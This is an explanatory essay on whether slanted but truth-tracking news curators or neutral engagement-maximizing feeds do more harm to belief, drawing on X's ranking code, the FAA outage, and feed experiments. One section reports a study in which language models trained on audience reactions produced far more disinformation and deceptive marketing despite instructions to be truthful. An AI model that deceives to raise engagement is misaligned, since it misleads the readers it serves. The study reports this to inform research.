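# Biased but truth-tracking curators compared with neutral engagement maximizers

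## What are the two curators, and how can each damage what people believe?

A curator is a person or program that selects, orders or summarises the items someone sees. Newspaper editors have long done this, ranking programs now do it for social media feeds, and AI assistants do it when a user asks for the day's news. Some curators follow a recognisable political or editorial line but still pass on what is true, while others have no line and show whatever draws the most reaction. It is an open question which kind does less damage to what people believe, and researchers have hardly ever compared the two on the same readers. Most of the evidence comes from related subjects, such as partisan television, public broadcasting and experiments on feed ranking, and it applies only partly to AI curators.

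On Friday 13 November 2026, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. Edwards (2026) reports in *Is Trump to blame for FAA outage?* that airlines cancelled some 12,000 flights that day, and that the trigger was routine network maintenance, in which a newly installed router overwhelmed the system. The White House had no indication of a "nefarious act", according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). By Sunday President Trump was blaming the Biden administration for the outage.

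Suppose that a reader gets her news about the air traffic control outage from an AI assistant that openly favours free markets but is good at filtering out false claims. It might lead with *Time to Privatize Air Traffic Control* (2026), in which the editors of National Review, a conservative magazine, blame "an unaccountable bureaucracy". She would learn that a faulty update apparently brought down the network, and that the FAA has spent a quarter of a century trying to replace its copper wires with fibre-optic cable. Nav Canada, the nonprofit that runs Canadian air traffic control, made most of the same change in 18 months. The editors favour private operation regardless of who is in office, and they even mention $12.5 billion that the FAA had already received for upgrades, which reflects badly on the Trump administration.

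She would probably not see Baxter (2026), *Trump's 'golden age of air travel'*. Holly Baxter reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy eventually attributed the failure to a single contractor making a small update, and takes this as a sign that private contracts make public services worse. Without this column, the reader would know much that is true but miss a fact that advocates of privatisation ought to answer. A slanted source can still include such a fact. The economist Alex Tabarrok has argued for privatisation for some time, but Tabarrok (2026), in *Privatize Air Traffic Control, Redux*, grants that a private contractor may well have caused the failure. He then argues that contracting out is different from privatisation.

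The same reader could instead have an engagement maximizer, a curator that orders items by the engagement it predicts they will get. Engagement means measured reactions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Grounded flights and outages at Microsoft and several banks helped spread rumours that week of a global blackout on 17 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day*, quotes a Facebook video with over 57,000 likes whose narrator speculated about an electromagnetic pulse, a grid shutdown or an "AI takeover". On TikTok, Briceño (2026), in *No evidence that a U.S. blackout is expected Nov. 17*, found a clip that someone had altered so that Trump appeared to announce a 90-day blackout, posted by an account that was promoting cryptocurrency. In Lead Stories' *Viral Video Of People Sleeping In US Airport During Ground Stop* (2026), fact-checkers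 judged that a video supposedly showing an airport during the grounding was likely made with AI.

Such items are good candidates for the top of an engagement-ranked feed. The example shows only that, because Wilkins gives no like count for an accurate report on the grounding for comparison. Experiments are needed to tell whether ranking for engagement favours falsehood in general. The maximizer would also show this reader the National Review editorial if she tended to reply to editorials.

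Most of those experiments use a chronological feed as their baseline. It shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. This feed is not especially accurate, because its quality depends entirely on whom the person follows.

### Slant

Slant is a systematic lean towards one side, either in which items a curator chooses or in how it frames them, and it doesn't require any false statements. Curators usually slant by omission, leaving out true items that count against their side. The dispute over who was to blame for the grounding involved a lot of slant. *FAA ground stop* (Jacobson, 2026) recounts that Republicans accused Biden's officials of mismanaging money for upgrades, while Democrats answered that Republicans had controlled the whole federal government for nearly two years and that Congress had already allocated billions. A curator on either side could fill a page with its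 own party's points without mentioning the paper trail of more than two decades, also described by Jacobson, that documents delays under presidents and Congresses of both parties.

A curator has an identifiable line when readers know its slant or can easily find it out. The website Hot Air, for example, calls itself a "leading conservative site" in its logo. Readers of such a site can discount, or correct for, its slant, for instance by giving less weight to its praise of a Republican official, though they may not do so in practice. An engagement maximizer has no such line to correct for. Its readers might learn to distrust popular posts in general, but they cannot tell from the curator's politics which way a given post is likely to err.

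### Truth-tracking

The idea of tracking the truth comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who wanted to distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he proposed that a person knows something only if it is true, the person believes it, and two further conditions hold. The person would not believe it if it were false, and would still believe it if it were true in slightly different circumstances. Someone who believes that no cyberattack grounded the planes because a coin came up heads fails this test, since the coin would have come up heads even if there had been an attack. An investigator who believes it after reading the network logs passes, provided that the logs would have looked different after an attack.

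Nozick's conditions concern a believer. They carry over to a curator if "believes" becomes "shows", and if frequencies over many items replace the question of what would have happened in a single case. That gives a ratio:

truth-tracking ratio = P(curator shows an item, if true) ÷ P(curator shows an item, if false)

Neither probability is informative alone, because a curator can avoid passing on any falsehood by showing nothing, and can avoid missing any truth by showing everything. A curator that picks items at random has a ratio of 1.

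Suppose 1,000 items about the grounding are in circulation, 800 true and 200 false (the figures are invented). The free-market assistant shows 80 of the true items and one of the false, or 10 per cent and 0.5 per cent, so its ratio is 20. The engagement maximizer shows 40 true items and 20 false ones, or 5 per cent and 10 per cent, so its ratio is one half. Before selection, the odds that an item is true are 4 to 1. Multiplying these odds by each curator's ratio gives the odds that an item it shows is true, which are 80 to 1 for the assistant and 2 to 1 for the maximizer. In this case the maximizer leaves its reader worse off than a random draw would. Real maximizers may well have ratios above 1, and there is no agreed ratio above which a curator counts as truth-tracking.

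Suppose that half of the 800 true items help the case for privatisation and half hurt it. The assistant's 80 true items could be 40 of each, or 70 that help and 10 that hurt, which would make it seven times as likely to show a truth that helps the case as one that hurts it. Its truth-tracking ratio is 20 either way, so slant and truth-tracking are separate properties. They are often linked in practice, because a partisan editor may check hostile claims hard and friendly ones lightly. A careful study would therefore calculate the ratio separately for claims that help the curator's side and claims that hurt it. It would also need another test for true items that mislead through selection, since they all count as successes in the ratio.

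The outages of that week include an example of each of the four combinations. Sexton's (2026) headline for conservative readers at Hot Air, *More Outages Today, Still No Evidence of Cyberattacks*, was accurate and rather dull. The example from the other side is the theories described in Forster's (2026) *Wild Trump Blackout Conspiracy Explodes After Outage Chaos*, not the report itself. Those theories tied the disruptions to Project 2025, a conservative plan for remaking the federal government.

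| | Truth-tracking | Not truth-tracking |
|---|---|---|
| **Slanted** | A conservative site reporting that there was still no evidence of cyberattacks (Sexton) | Posts blaming the outages on Project 2025 (the theories that Forster describes) |
| **Not slanted** | An account of FAA delays under both parties (Jacobson) | TikTok posts announcing a 90-day blackout (the claim that Briceño checked) |

One item cannot show what a curator is like, so each cell stands for a curator that regularly shows items of that kind. Some readers would dispute where Jacobson's article is placed, because it appeared on PolitiFact, a fact-checking site that conservatives have often accused of leaning left. The most important comparison is between the curator in the top left cell and one with no political aim and a poor or middling ratio. The second curator belongs on the bottom row only if its output happens to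 be balanced.

### What "neutral" means

An engagement maximizer is neutral in the sense that it has no political aim, but its output can still be unbalanced. If angry posts about Biden draw more replies than angry posts about Trump in a given week, the maximizer will show more of the Biden posts, and the feed will lean even though nobody chose that.

A neutral engagement maximizer can also serve other people's aims. *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) reports figures from the monitoring firm PeakMetrics, which attributed roughly 30 per cent of conspiracy posts about several of the outages to suspected bots. The firm said most of the bot activity was aimed at "gaming the platforms' algorithms". During an outage at Workday, suspected bots wrote 34 per cent of the conspiracy posts, but also 27 per cent of the others. PeakMetrics counted posts,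 not views, so the figures do not show how many people saw the bots' posts.

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that bias typically involves a systematic departure, not just random error, from a norm or standard of correctness. The same conduct may depart from one norm while meeting another, so whether a curator is biased depends on the norm used to judge it. If the norm is to give each side its due, the free-market assistant is biased and a maximizer with a mixed audience may not be. If the norm is to put true and important items first, the maximizer is biased whenever the items that draw the most reaction are not the most important. A curator that is neutral between parties may therefore still be heavily biased towards whatever is alarming.

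### Four kinds of damage

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a way to choose among norms. In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), he argued for judging social practices, including the press, by how much true belief they produce on the questions that interest people. He scores a true belief as 1, a false belief as 0, and no opinion as 0.5. Partial confidence earns a partial score, so someone who is 70 per cent sure of a truth gets 0.7.

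Two questions about the grounding illustrate this: whether a cyberattack caused it, and whether a contractor's update played a part. A reader with no opinion on either starts with 0.5 for each, a total of 1.0. The free-market assistant makes her 95 per cent sure that there was no attack but leaves out the contractor, so her total rises to 0.95 plus 0.5, or 1.45. The maximizer makes her 70 per cent sure that there was an attack and also leaves out the contractor, so her total falls to 0.3 plus 0.5, or 0.8. But if the free-market assistant's items also leave her 90 per cent sure that no contractor was involved, her total is only 1.05, which removes nearly all of the gain.

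On Goldman's scale, an omission that leaves a reader without an opinion does less damage than a falsehood she believes, but an omission that leads her to the wrong conclusion can do about as much. The result also depends heavily on which questions are on the list. Some questions, such as whether a privatised system would have avoided the failure, cannot be included yet because nobody knows the answer.

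Epistemic damage, meaning harm to what people believe and how well they judge it, takes four forms, and researchers measure each of them differently.

The most obvious damage is false beliefs. Researchers measure it by asking participants to rate the accuracy of true and false statements, then subtracting the average rating of the false ones from the average rating of the true ones. The engagement maximizer is the more likely cause. But likes are poor evidence of belief. Watford (2026) cautions in *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories* that attention to the blackout predictions does not mean that many people accepted them.

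A knowledge quiz, usually multiple choice, can measure ignorance of important facts. With four options, a person who knows nothing gets a quarter of the answers right on average by guessing, and a wrong answer may come from ignorance or from a firm false belief, so good quizzes include a "don't know" option. Both curators may cause ignorance. The biased one leaves out facts that don't suit its position, and the engagement maximizer leaves out dull ones, such as a twenty-year delay in replacing telephone circuits. The quiz questions also depend on someone's view of which facts matter, and that view can be biased too.

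Researchers measure misplaced confidence by comparing how sure people say they are with how often they are right. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of ten answers and gets six right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Overconfidence is the damage most often suspected of slanted but accurate sources, because a reader who meets only the good arguments for privatisation will think the case stronger than it is unless she allows for the slant. Engagement ranking may produce overconfidence in a different way. Sabin describes suspected bots circulating identical posts about the Microsoft outage, and someone scrolling past can mistake five copies of one claim for five independent reports.

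The fourth kind of damage is distrust of reliable sources. Surveys ask people to rate their trust in particular outlets or agencies. The useful measure is the gap between trust in reliable sources and trust in unreliable ones, since losing trust in a fraudulent site does no damage. A biased curator may cause this distrust by repeatedly attacking its rivals, and an engagement maximizer may cause it by spreading false alarms. The blackout rumour was linked to a routine test of the national emergency alert system, and some of the emergency management experts in Watford's report warn that false alarms can undermine public trust in official warnings when a real disaster comes.

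Many studies of partisan media and feeds report affective polarization instead of any of these four. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 to 100. A person can dislike the other party intensely and still have accurate beliefs about why the planes stopped, so a change in that gap is at best indirect evidence about what a curator does to belief.

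## Does ranking for engagement favour sensational falsehood?

An engagement maximizer ignores whether an item is true, but it will still favour falsehood if false items draw more reactions than true ones, or if it gives more weight to the kinds of reactions that false items draw. The weighting is easier to examine because X (formerly Twitter) publishes much of the code behind its main feed. The August 2026 release included the weight of each reaction, according to a TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot.

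### How reactions become an order

According to X (2026), the "For You" feed starts with a pool of posts from accounts the user follows and posts from strangers that a machine-learning system retrieves, and a single model based on the AI model Grok ranks them all. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), an unsigned, AI-assisted walkthrough of the August code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts.

For each candidate, the model predicts about sixty things that this particular reader might do. She might like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it. The model also predicts how many seconds she will spend looking. The program then multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

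score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + … + (weight of a report × chance of a report)

Unwelcome reactions have negative weights. Truman Dickerson, a reporter at Business Insider, found the main weights in the August code, and Social Media Today lists them. A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a copied link 20, while "not interested" has a weight of −43 and a report −234. Rare reactions need large weights to make any difference, because the predicted chance of each is tiny.

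The program then adjusts some of the scores. For example, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, and a post from a stranger keeps 75 per cent. The program sorts the posts, takes the top 50, drops any that fail a separate set of visibility rules, and shows 35.

Suppose the feed is ranking two posts about the November grounding for the same reader, both from accounts she follows. One accurately says that routine maintenance and a new router stopped the flights. The other is the altered clip in which Trump appears to announce a 90-day blackout. The table uses the August weights and invented chances. The points are the weight times the chance in per cent.

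| Predicted reaction | Weight | Accurate post: chance | Points | False clip: chance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 6% | 3.00 | 4% | 2.00 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 1.00 | 1.5% | 1.50 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 2.50 | 2% | 10.00 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.1% | 2.00 | 0.4% | 8.00 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 0.05% | −2.15 | 0.2% | −8.60 |
| Report | −234 | 0.002% | −0.47 | 0.02% | −4.68 |
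| **Score** | | | **5.88** | | **8.22** |

The clip scores higher because of replies and copied links, even though the reader is more likely to like the accurate post and ten times as likely to report the clip. She might reply only to point out that the clip is a fake, or copy the link to warn her brother, but either would raise the clip's score.

A 0.04 per cent chance of a report, instead of 0.02, would be enough to reverse this result, because the clip's score would fall to 3.54. That chance is a prediction about one reader, so X does not take 234 points off a post each time somebody reports it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) confuses predicted chances with counts.

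The weights also change. Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code with an AI model's help, found in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December 2026 a like was worth 0.708 and the penalty for "not interested" had gone up four times since August, to 55.72. With only those two weights changed, the clip scores 6.51 and the accurate post 6.49. If the clip came from a stranger, it would keep 75 per cent of its score, or 4.88, and fall well below the accurate post.

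X has also begun to label posts that fish for replies. X says it doesn't count predicted replies when ranking these posts, though Mick could not confirm that the rule was live. Without its reply points, the clip would score −3.49 and rank below every post with a positive score. But the label doesn't depend on whether a post is true, so a false clip that people reply to and share without being prompted would keep its points.

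The published weights also leave out the other half of the calculation, the predictions that X's model learned to make from past reactions. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out that any bias now sits inside the trained model, where a reader of the code cannot see it. Whether the model gives false posts higher predicted chances of a reaction, as in the table, depends on how people have reacted to true and false posts before.

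### Do false stories draw more reactions?

The best-known evidence comes from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018). *The spread of true and false news online* traced about 126,000 Twitter cascades, or chains of retweets starting from a single post, from 2006 to 2017. It included only stories that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had ruled on. The top 1 per cent of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Even after allowing for differences between the accounts that posted them, people were 70 per cent more likely to retweet a false story than a true one.

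Bots didn't explain why false stories spread more than true ones, since bots spread both at about the same rate. The researchers pointed to novelty instead. False stories differed more from what users had recently seen, and people replied to them with more surprise and disgust.

As a rough estimate from the 70 per cent figure, an engagement maximizer that showed stories in proportion to their chance of a retweet would be 1.7 times as likely to show a false story as a true one. Its truth-tracking ratio would be 1 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.6, which is worse than picking stories at random. But real feeds count many things besides retweets. Under X's August weights, raising the chance of a repost from 1 per cent to 1.7 per cent adds only 0.7 points to a post's score, and a slightly higher chance that a reader replies could add more.

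Vosoughi and his co-authors had reported that false stories spread faster, deeper and more broadly than true ones. Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the same data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*. Large cascades tend to be deep and broad whatever their content, so they compared true and false cascades of equal size, and almost all of the differences in shape disappeared. False stories seem to produce larger cascades because they are slightly more contagious, not because they travel through a network in a special way.

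The reanalysis therefore removes the more dramatic claims about how falsehood spreads, but it leaves the difference in size, which is what matters for a curator that counts reactions. There are two other reasons for caution. Fact-checkers choose stories that somebody doubts, so the sample leaves out routine true reports that nobody questioned. And Twitter showed posts in roughly chronological order until 2016, so most of the data describes what people chose to share before ranking had much influence.

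### The feedback loop

Once a program ranks posts, it changes the reactions it will later learn from, because people click on what is at the top. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) built a mathematical model of this loop in *Ranking for engagement*. In the model, people want to learn an unknown quantity, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each person starts with a private impression, and these impressions scatter around the truth in a bell curve. The news items scatter around the truth too. Nobody in the model lies, and an item is bad only to the extent that it is far from the truth.

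A dividing line separates the two sides of the question, for instance those for the vaccine and those against it. Before clicking, a reader can see which side an item is on, but not how far out it is. Most readers prefer to click on their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top. After clicking, a reader may "highlight" the item, meaning that she likes or shares it. She does this only if the item is close to her own impression, and she does it more readily the further her impression lies from the dividing line. In the simplest version of their formula, the chance that a reader is of the kind that highlights is

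p = 1 − exp(−d² ÷ 2)

where d is her distance from the line in standard deviations. A reader a quarter of a standard deviation from the line highlights a congenial item about 3 per cent of the time. At one standard deviation the figure is 39 per cent, and at two it is 86 per cent.

The platform adds 1 to an item's popularity for a click and 1 + η for a click with a highlight (a like or share), where η is a weight the platform chooses. An item's popularity grows roughly in proportion to 1 + η × h, where h is the share of people clicking who go on to highlight it. In round figures, h might be 2 per cent for an item close to the truth and 12 per cent for one far to one side of it. With η at zero, the two items gain popularity at the same rate. With η at 10 the rates are 1.2 and 2.2, and with η at 50 they are 2 and 7. The item further from the truth rises in the ranking, more people see it, and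 some of them highlight it too.

Raising η therefore increases engagement, which the platform wants, but it also increases misinformation, which Germano and his co-authors define as the average distance between the truth and the items people click on. They call this effect "crowding-out the truth". They find that tailoring the ranking to each side raises engagement and polarization further but has little effect on misinformation. They propose a tax on each like or share, so that the platform would gain less by giving those reactions a high weight.

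The result depends on where the truth lies. In the version published in the Journal of Public Economics in 2026, Germano and colleagues assume that the dividing line is close to the truth, and for their main proofs they set the two equal. The people furthest from the line, who do most of the liking and sharing, are therefore also the most wrong. That seems reasonable for many disputes, but where a committed minority is right and the middle is mistaken, the same loop could push the truth up the ranking. The model also concerns honest items that contain errors, which are quite different from a fabricated announcement of a blackout.

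The economists looked for real-world evidence in Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" update of early 2018, which gave more weight to shares and reactions, much like an increase in η. Using surveys from Italy and the United States, they compared people who relied on the internet, and Facebook in particular, for political information with people who did not, before and after the change. Relative to the second group, the first became significantly more likely to report extreme political positions, and its affective polarization grew.

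This method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. But Italy held a general election in March 2018, only weeks after the update, and a campaign fought partly online could have affected internet users differently. More importantly, the surveys measured extremism and hostility, not false beliefs, so the part of the theory about misinformation is still untested.

### What ranking adds to a feed

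To isolate the effect of ranking, a researcher needs to compare a ranked feed with an unranked one for the same person. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from her ranked timeline and covered the page so that she could not read them yet. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts she followed. She then rated all the tweets in mixed order.

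The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68 per cent of the chronological ones. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Reading them made participants feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). The language model GPT-4 also rated the content of the tweets, with broadly similar results.

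The researchers expected ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, because a platform wants people to come back. Readers instead reported more of all four emotions in the survey, including happiness and anger. This was the only one of the team's five main predictions that failed.

Participants also said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it, and they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had picked. Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the tweets each participant said they valued most, and found it less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement timeline. But it may have reinforced readers' existing opinions, because people tend to value tweets that agree with them. A curator that follows readers' stated preferences could therefore reduce sensationalism while giving them fewer reasons to change their minds.

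The audit is good evidence that ranking for engagement favours anger beyond the effect of whom people choose to follow. It isn't evidence about falsehood, because the survey had no question about whether tweets were true, and an angry tweet can be accurate.

*Evaluating Twitter's algorithmic amplification of low-credibility content* (Corsi, 2024) addresses the question more directly, comparing views of about 2.7 million posts on COVID-19 and climate change from January 2023. Among posts with similar engagement from accounts of similar size, those that linked to low-credibility websites got more views overall. Most of the difference came from highly popular posts by accounts with many followers. Corsi observed the platform from outside and could not compare two feeds for the same user, so something other than the ranking may explain part of the gap.

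The feed still favoured anger after Twitter became X. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (August 2026) described a Stanford-led study of 715 Americans which found that the feed "mistakes outrage for interest". Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that this happened because the algorithm gives unequal weight to different kinds of engagement (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

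X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely agreed about the cause. In a post quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026), he said that the prediction of replies had contributed most, because angry replies led people to see more of the same. He said X had since given that prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts and that the problem had shrunk. In the code, the change adds 15 to a reply weight of 5 when the reader and the author follow each other, which quadruples the weight. Angry posts by strangers keep their reply points but face stronger competition from friends' posts.

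### How much falsehood do people actually see?

Even if ranking gives falsehood some advantage, the effect on most people may be small. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, reviewed the research and concluded that average exposure to false and inflammatory content is low. They found that a narrow fringe accounts for much of the exposure, and that many in this group seek the content out. They also argued that critics blame algorithms too readily for this exposure.

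*Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) matched Twitter accounts to voter records and found that 1 per cent of the users accounted for 80 per cent of the exposure to fake news sources. Studies of YouTube, which Milli and her co-authors summarise, found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, whereas early critics had thought that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step towards extremist videos.

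If this is right, an ordinary reader of an engagement-ranked feed loses less to falsehood than the worked example suggests, and most of the damage falls on a minority. That damage can still be serious, and Budak and her co-authors want platforms held accountable for what happens to the most exposed users. Their evidence comes mainly from the United States and other Western countries, and much of it is based on counts of visits to, or posts from, websites on a list of unreliable publishers. These counts would miss an altered video posted by an unknown TikTok account, the form much of the November blackout rumour took.

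The most direct experiment on this question gave an unexpected result. For three months around the 2020 American election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academic researchers change the feeds of consenting users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one. More than 23,000 people took part on Facebook and more than 21,000 on Instagram.

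On both platforms, the people with chronological feeds spent less time and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. The ranked feed therefore seems to have been better at limiting untrustworthy sources but worse at limiting uncivil content. After three months, the groups did not differ significantly in political knowledge or affective polarization.

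*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion experiment that removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Participants saw less content from untrustworthy sources, but they also saw less political news overall and ended up knowing less about the news. The reshared posts evidently included a good deal that was true and useful, so a curator that left them all out would reduce exposure to untrustworthy sources but also leave people less informed.

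Critics soon disputed what the chronological-feed result meant. Around the 2020 election, Facebook introduced emergency measures to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that the share of news from untrustworthy sources in users' feeds dropped by about a quarter after these changes. The measures altered the ranked feed during the experiment, so the group that kept this feed saw less misinformation than it would have a few months earlier. The critics showed that the result could not establish how Facebook's ranking usually works, but not that the ranked feed would normally have been worse than the chronological one.

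Facebook was not a pure engagement maximizer in 2020. Even before the emergency measures, it ranked posts lower if its fact-checking partners had rated them false, so its feed combined an engagement score with a truth-tracking filter. The experiment shows that such a combination can expose people to fewer unreliable sources than a chronological feed. It can't show what the engagement score would have done alone, and no platform has published an experiment that removes the filter and keeps the score.

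Germano and his co-authors see another reason the experiment might miss some effects of ranking. Its participants were a small, self-selected part of the platform, and their new feeds did not change what everyone else posted. When a platform changes the ranking for all its users, as Facebook did in 2018, publishers and politicians can adapt to it. They will write more of whatever it rewards, and after a while even a reader with a chronological feed would see the difference.

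### Writing for the ranking

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied this kind of adaptation with language models in place of publishers. The models competed to write sales pitches, election speeches and social media posts, and another language model, playing different characters in a simulated audience, chose the winning versions. The researchers then trained the writing models on those versions. In one form of the training, the writing models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

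As the models did better with their audiences, they also produced more deceptive content, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful and keep to the facts they were given. In the social media task, a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. In the election task, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist language. In the sales task, a 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing.

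The 188.6 per cent figure is a relative increase. Disinformation nearly tripled, which could mean a rise from 2 posts in a hundred to about 6, or from 20 to 58, so the figure does not show that most posts became false. The characters' choices may also differ from what real people click on. Two open models with about eight billion parameters each generated the posts, and they are far smaller than the assistants that people now use for news.

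The experiment also doesn't test curation directly, because El and Zou trained the models to write posts, not to choose among them. A curator that only selects posts can show only the falsehoods that others have written, but an AI assistant that writes its own summaries could learn to add sensational falsehoods itself if its developer trained it on users' reactions.

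## Is an engagement maximizer politically neutral?

The best evidence on how far an engagement-ranked feed leans politically, and on whether the lean changes anyone's mind, comes from X.

### A seven-week experiment

In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Each person was randomly assigned one of the two feeds and received a small payment for staying on it for about seven weeks between July and September. 4,965 people answered the surveys at both the start and end.

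About three-quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed, which is X's default. The design therefore contains two experiments. It measures the effect of turning the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and the effect of turning it off among the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed.

Several hundred participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. The language model Llama 3 then sorted the posts by political leaning and type of account.

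| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| News organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% | −58.1% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +27.4% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +21.5% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% | +19.9% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% | +3.1% |

(The last column adjusts for differences between users, so it doesn't exactly match the raw shares.) Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one, so the ranking clearly favoured what people react to.

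The ranked feed leaned right only in comparison with the accounts participants had chosen to follow. It still contained almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, because 46 per cent of the sample were Democrats and 21 per cent Republicans. Someone whose norm is equal space for both sides could say that the algorithm brought the feed slightly closer to balance. As Thomas Kelly argues, whether something counts as biased depends on the norm used to judge it.

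People who switched to the ranked feed became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of questions about policies and current news. If scores follow a bell curve, the average switcher ended up at about the 55th percentile of the people who stayed on the chronological feed. Switchers were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They also gave more priority to issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.

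Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. Neither switch changed people's party identification or affective polarization. The rightward shift seems to have come mostly from Republicans and Independents, with Democrats hardly moving, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

These are changes in opinion, and the surveys did not test whether anyone came to believe something false. Whether immigration matters more than other issues is a judgement, and a person might revise it after reading something true that the accounts she followed had left out. The experiment shows that an unannounced lean can change opinions. The fall in posts by news organisations is the result most likely to have affected what participants knew, but no quiz tested whether they knew less afterwards.

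### Why turning the algorithm off did not undo its effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. People who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative accounts, especially those of activists. Once a user follows an account, its posts can appear in both feeds. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

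Most long-standing users of the ranked feed had presumably already followed such accounts. Turning off the algorithm removed strangers' posts, but users still followed those accounts. The same process may explain why the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The researchers randomly selected who switched feeds, but people had chosen their original feeds themselves. Those who started on the chronological feed were older, better educated, and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the two groups to look alike, but they concede that traits they did not measure, such as a desire for control, could affect both the choice of feed and the response to new content.

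### The lean before Musk

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) found a political lean in data from April to August 2020, before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. The researchers all worked at Twitter or consulted for it, and they had access to an unusual control group, a random 1 per cent of users whom Twitter left on the chronological feed when it introduced ranking in 2016.

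The researchers measured how many more people a party's tweets reached in ranked feeds than in chronological ones, adjusting for the sizes of the two groups. An amplification of 0 per cent means equal reach, and 100 per cent means double. They compared the largest mainstream left and right parties in seven countries. Ranking amplified the right significantly more in the United States, Japan, Britain, France, Spain and Canada, but there was no significant difference in Germany. Canada had one of the widest gaps, with 43 per cent for the Liberals and 167 per cent for the Conservatives. In Britain the figures were 112 per cent for Labour and 176 per cent for the Conservatives.

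An analysis of individual politicians, however, found no association between party and amplification. Both results can hold because politicians share audiences. Suppose two members of a party have the same 100 readers, and ranking brings each of them 100 more. The party then reaches 200 people if both gain the same new readers, and 300 if they gain different ones.

Ranking also generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones, contrary to what many critics expected. Among American news outlets, it amplified right-leaning sources slightly more than left-leaning ones, though the size of the gap depended on whose ratings of media bias the researchers used. Members of the control group saw posts that users of the ranked feed had shared, which probably made the measured differences smaller than the real ones.

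### Where an undeclared lean could come from

Twitter's staff could not say why the right gained from its algorithm. In a 2021 post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Twitter research reveals its algorithm prefers right-leaning content*, Rumman Chowdhury, who directed the company's research on this, asked whether the cause was "unintended model bias", what and how people tweet, or both. Later work suggests three possible causes: which users react most, what content is available, and what the platform's owner chooses.

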